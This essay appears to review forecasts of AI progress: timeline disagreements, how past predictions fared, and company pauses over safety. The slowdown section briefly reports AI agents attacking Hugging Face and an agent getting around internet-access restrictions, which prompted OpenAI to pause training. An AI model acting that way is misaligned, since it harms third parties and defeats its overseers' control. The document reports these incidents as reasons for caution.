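Forecasters also differ in how much weight they give to work outside tests. Malcolm Murray, who helped write the *International AI Safety Report*, said in January 2026 that many people had lengthened their timelines as they realised how uneven AI's performance is. HotNews.ro's *Expertul în AI care a făcut o previziune sumbră* (2026) reports that he also expected "enormous inertia" in the real world to delay social change. Such inertia is a good reason to expect the whole economy to be automated late, but a weaker reason to expect a late Superhuman AI Researcher, which only has to work inside one AI company.

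The disagreement about bottlenecks is partly about timing. Ord expects "appreciable slowing in 2027+" because the inputs can't keep growing exponentially. The AI Futures Project also models slower growth in compute, but expects AI to take over research before the slowdown has much effect. Both could be right about chips and budgets, but they disagree about whether research automation will arrive first. If it came two or three years later, what follows could be very different.

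How much forecasters expect automated research to speed up progress matters far more for what they predict after the first superhuman researcher than for when they predict it will arrive. Lifland and colleagues get an arrival date in 2027 just by continuing the recent pace, with no further speed-up. But without a strong feedback loop, getting from automated research to automated white-collar work could take many years.

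The assumption that research taste will keep improving most needs testing. In August, Lifland and colleagues cited preliminary results from P-Zero Research in which Claude Opus 5 matched human experts at research taste, but the tasks had verifiable answers. Models still do poorly on METR's open-ended judgement tasks. If judgement improves much more slowly than the skills a program can score, a Superhuman AI Researcher could arrive years later than forecast even if benchmark scores stay on trend.

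### How earlier forecasts turned out

Forecasters have both underestimated and overestimated progress in AI. Herbert Simon, one of the founders of the field, was too optimistic, for example, when he predicted in 1965 that within twenty years machines would be able to do any work a person can do. In 2016 the neural-network pioneer Geoffrey Hinton said hospitals should stop training radiologists because AI would read scans better within five years, or perhaps ten, but hospitals still need radiologists.

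Forecasts of test results have more often been too low than too high. In 2021 forecasters commissioned by the researcher Jacob Steinhardt expected the best score on MATH, a set of competition problems, to be about 13% in June 2022, but it was 50%. In a 2022 tournament run by the Forecasting Research Institute, AI experts expected a gold-medal performance at the International Mathematical Olympiad in 2030, and superforecasters expected it in 2035. OpenAI and Google DeepMind both reported one in July 2025. In the AI Impacts surveys, the forecast date for machines that do every task better than humans moved from 2060 to 2047 between 2022 and 2023. The Forecasting Research Institute says recent benchmark results suggest that its median expert still substantially underestimates progress.

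Kokotajlo's 2021 essay "What 2026 Looks Like" is one of the more successful long forecasts. Astral Codex Ten's *Introducing AI 2027* judges it broadly right, though AI beat people at the board game Diplomacy in late 2022 rather than in 2025 as predicted, and the expected rise in AI-generated propaganda had not happened. Its author helped write *AI 2027*, so he was not a neutral judge.

*AI 2027* itself, published in April 2025, has had a more complicated record. It describes AI research speeding up sharply in 2027 and superintelligence, AI far beyond human ability, by early 2028. In AXRP's *50* (2026), a podcast interview, Lifland explained that this timeline was close to Kokotajlo's median when the group began writing. The group then changed its mind twice:

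| Date | Forecast |
|---|---|
| December 2025 | Automated Coder in May 2031 and superintelligence in July 2034 (the model's central dates). Kokotajlo's own median for the coder was late 2029 |
| Early 2026 | Kokotajlo's median for the Automated Coder moves to mid-2028 |
| August 2026 | Slightly earlier than before, and more confident |
| November 2026 | Superhuman AI Researcher likely in 2027 |

The change to mid-2028 comes from AI Futures Project's *Q1 2026 Timelines Update*. In August, Kokotajlo had become more confident partly because three extrapolation methods gave almost the same answer. But all three used his guesses for the parameters, so their agreement was weak evidence.

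When the group graded *AI 2027*, it found that events were moving at about 65% of the predicted pace. The blog Second Thoughts objected that this figure mostly reflected benchmark scores and data-centre construction, and that uplift had reached only 17% of its predicted level. In reply, a defender of the scenario pointed out that AI companies' revenue had since overtaken the prediction. By August the group put the overall pace at 70–90%, and in November it calculated that the speed-up due to AI was five months ahead of the scenario, if METR was right. The grade has changed so much in a few months that it is difficult to call the forecast either a success or a failure yet.

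In August 2025, Redwood Research's *My AGI timeline updates from GPT-5 (and 2025 so far)* also lowered the chance of fully automated AI research before 2028, because progress that year had not been unusually fast. It judged that most paths to such an early date would need a large breakthrough. METR's later finding makes that look too pessimistic, though 2028 has not arrived. Anthropic had predicted "powerful AI", roughly a system more capable than Nobel laureates in most fields, by early 2027. Redwood Research's *What's up with Anthropic predicting AGI by early 2027?* argued that this was unlikely. As of December 2026, Anthropic's researchers still used AI mainly as an assistant, so the prediction will probably fail, but perhaps by less than its critics expected.

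These examples are too few and too easy to cherry-pick to give an error rate. They do suggest that people predict too late a date for AI to pass a well-defined test and too early a date for it to replace a profession. How to correct a forecast for past errors therefore depends on which kind of milestone it concerns.

### Slowing down by choice

Most of these forecasts assume that companies develop AI as fast as they can, a condition Lifland and colleagues have stated explicitly since August. That assumption is no longer safe. OpenAI paused part of its reinforcement learning for two weeks after its agents attacked the AI company Hugging Face in July. In September it stopped training its most capable models after an agent got around restrictions on internet access, and said it would resume once it was confident in additional safeguards.

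In *We Must Pace the Frontier*, Anthropic's chief executive, Amodei (2026), wrote in September that AI had been advancing extremely fast since about the summer and that developers must slow down so that work on risks could catch up. Under his plan, as described in The Indian Express' *Anthropic co-founder’s 3 steps to pace AI development*, independent evaluators would work inside AI companies, companies in democratic countries would agree on safety standards and limits on the pace of progress, and governments would then seek a global agreement. He thought even "an extra year or two" before AI reached critical levels of capability could greatly reduce the risk. OpenAI, Google DeepMind and SpaceXAI supported the call, as The Indian Express reports, but Jensen Huang and Donald Trump did not.

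In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, Amodei (2026) added proposals for legislation in November and announced steps at Anthropic. The company delayed the start of pretraining for its next model from November to January. According to WPXI's *Anthropic delays the training of its latest AI model over safety concerns*, no specific incident prompted the delay, and Anthropic will extend it if safety work has not progressed enough by January. Amodei still considers a complete halt "both infeasible and undesirable". Scripps News' *Anthropic is pausing the release of advanced AI models to improve safety* reports that Anthropic has also paused the general release of new advanced models and will wait 14 days before using a newly trained model for AI research.

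A six-week delay is too small to show clearly in the data. At the recent rate of 14 to 16 points a year, it would reduce progress on the Epoch Capabilities Index by less than two points. Anthropic can also continue its research and acquire chips in the meantime. If its computing power grew as fast as the world's, it would have 11% more after six weeks, so the delayed training run could be larger.

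A coordinated slowdown of a year or two would be much more visible. It could produce a plateau without anyone having reached a technical limit. At a technical limit, models improve less than expected even though developers spend more. If developers choose to slow down, they put in less effort or withhold the results, and further effort might improve models as much as before. Pauses over safety can be a sign of rapid progress, since Amodei gave the speed of recent advances as one of his reasons.

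Public benchmark scores alone aren't enough to distinguish a technical plateau from a deliberate slowdown, particularly if companies keep their best models private. A company with a disappointing model could also present a delay as a safety measure. The performance of unreleased models for a given amount of compute would be better evidence, as would continued progress at rivals that did not slow down. METR found no significant bottleneck at Anthropic shortly before the delay, which makes a hidden technical failure there less likely.

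A forecast that assumes no restraint has to be adjusted for the chance of a slowdown before it can predict what will happen. Suppose a milestone has a 60% chance of arriving by some date if companies go as fast as they can, but only a 10% chance if they or governments slow development substantially. If the chance of such a slowdown is 30%, the overall chance is 45% (0.7 × 0.6 + 0.3 × 0.1). If the date passed without the milestone, the forecast of what was technically possible could still have been right.
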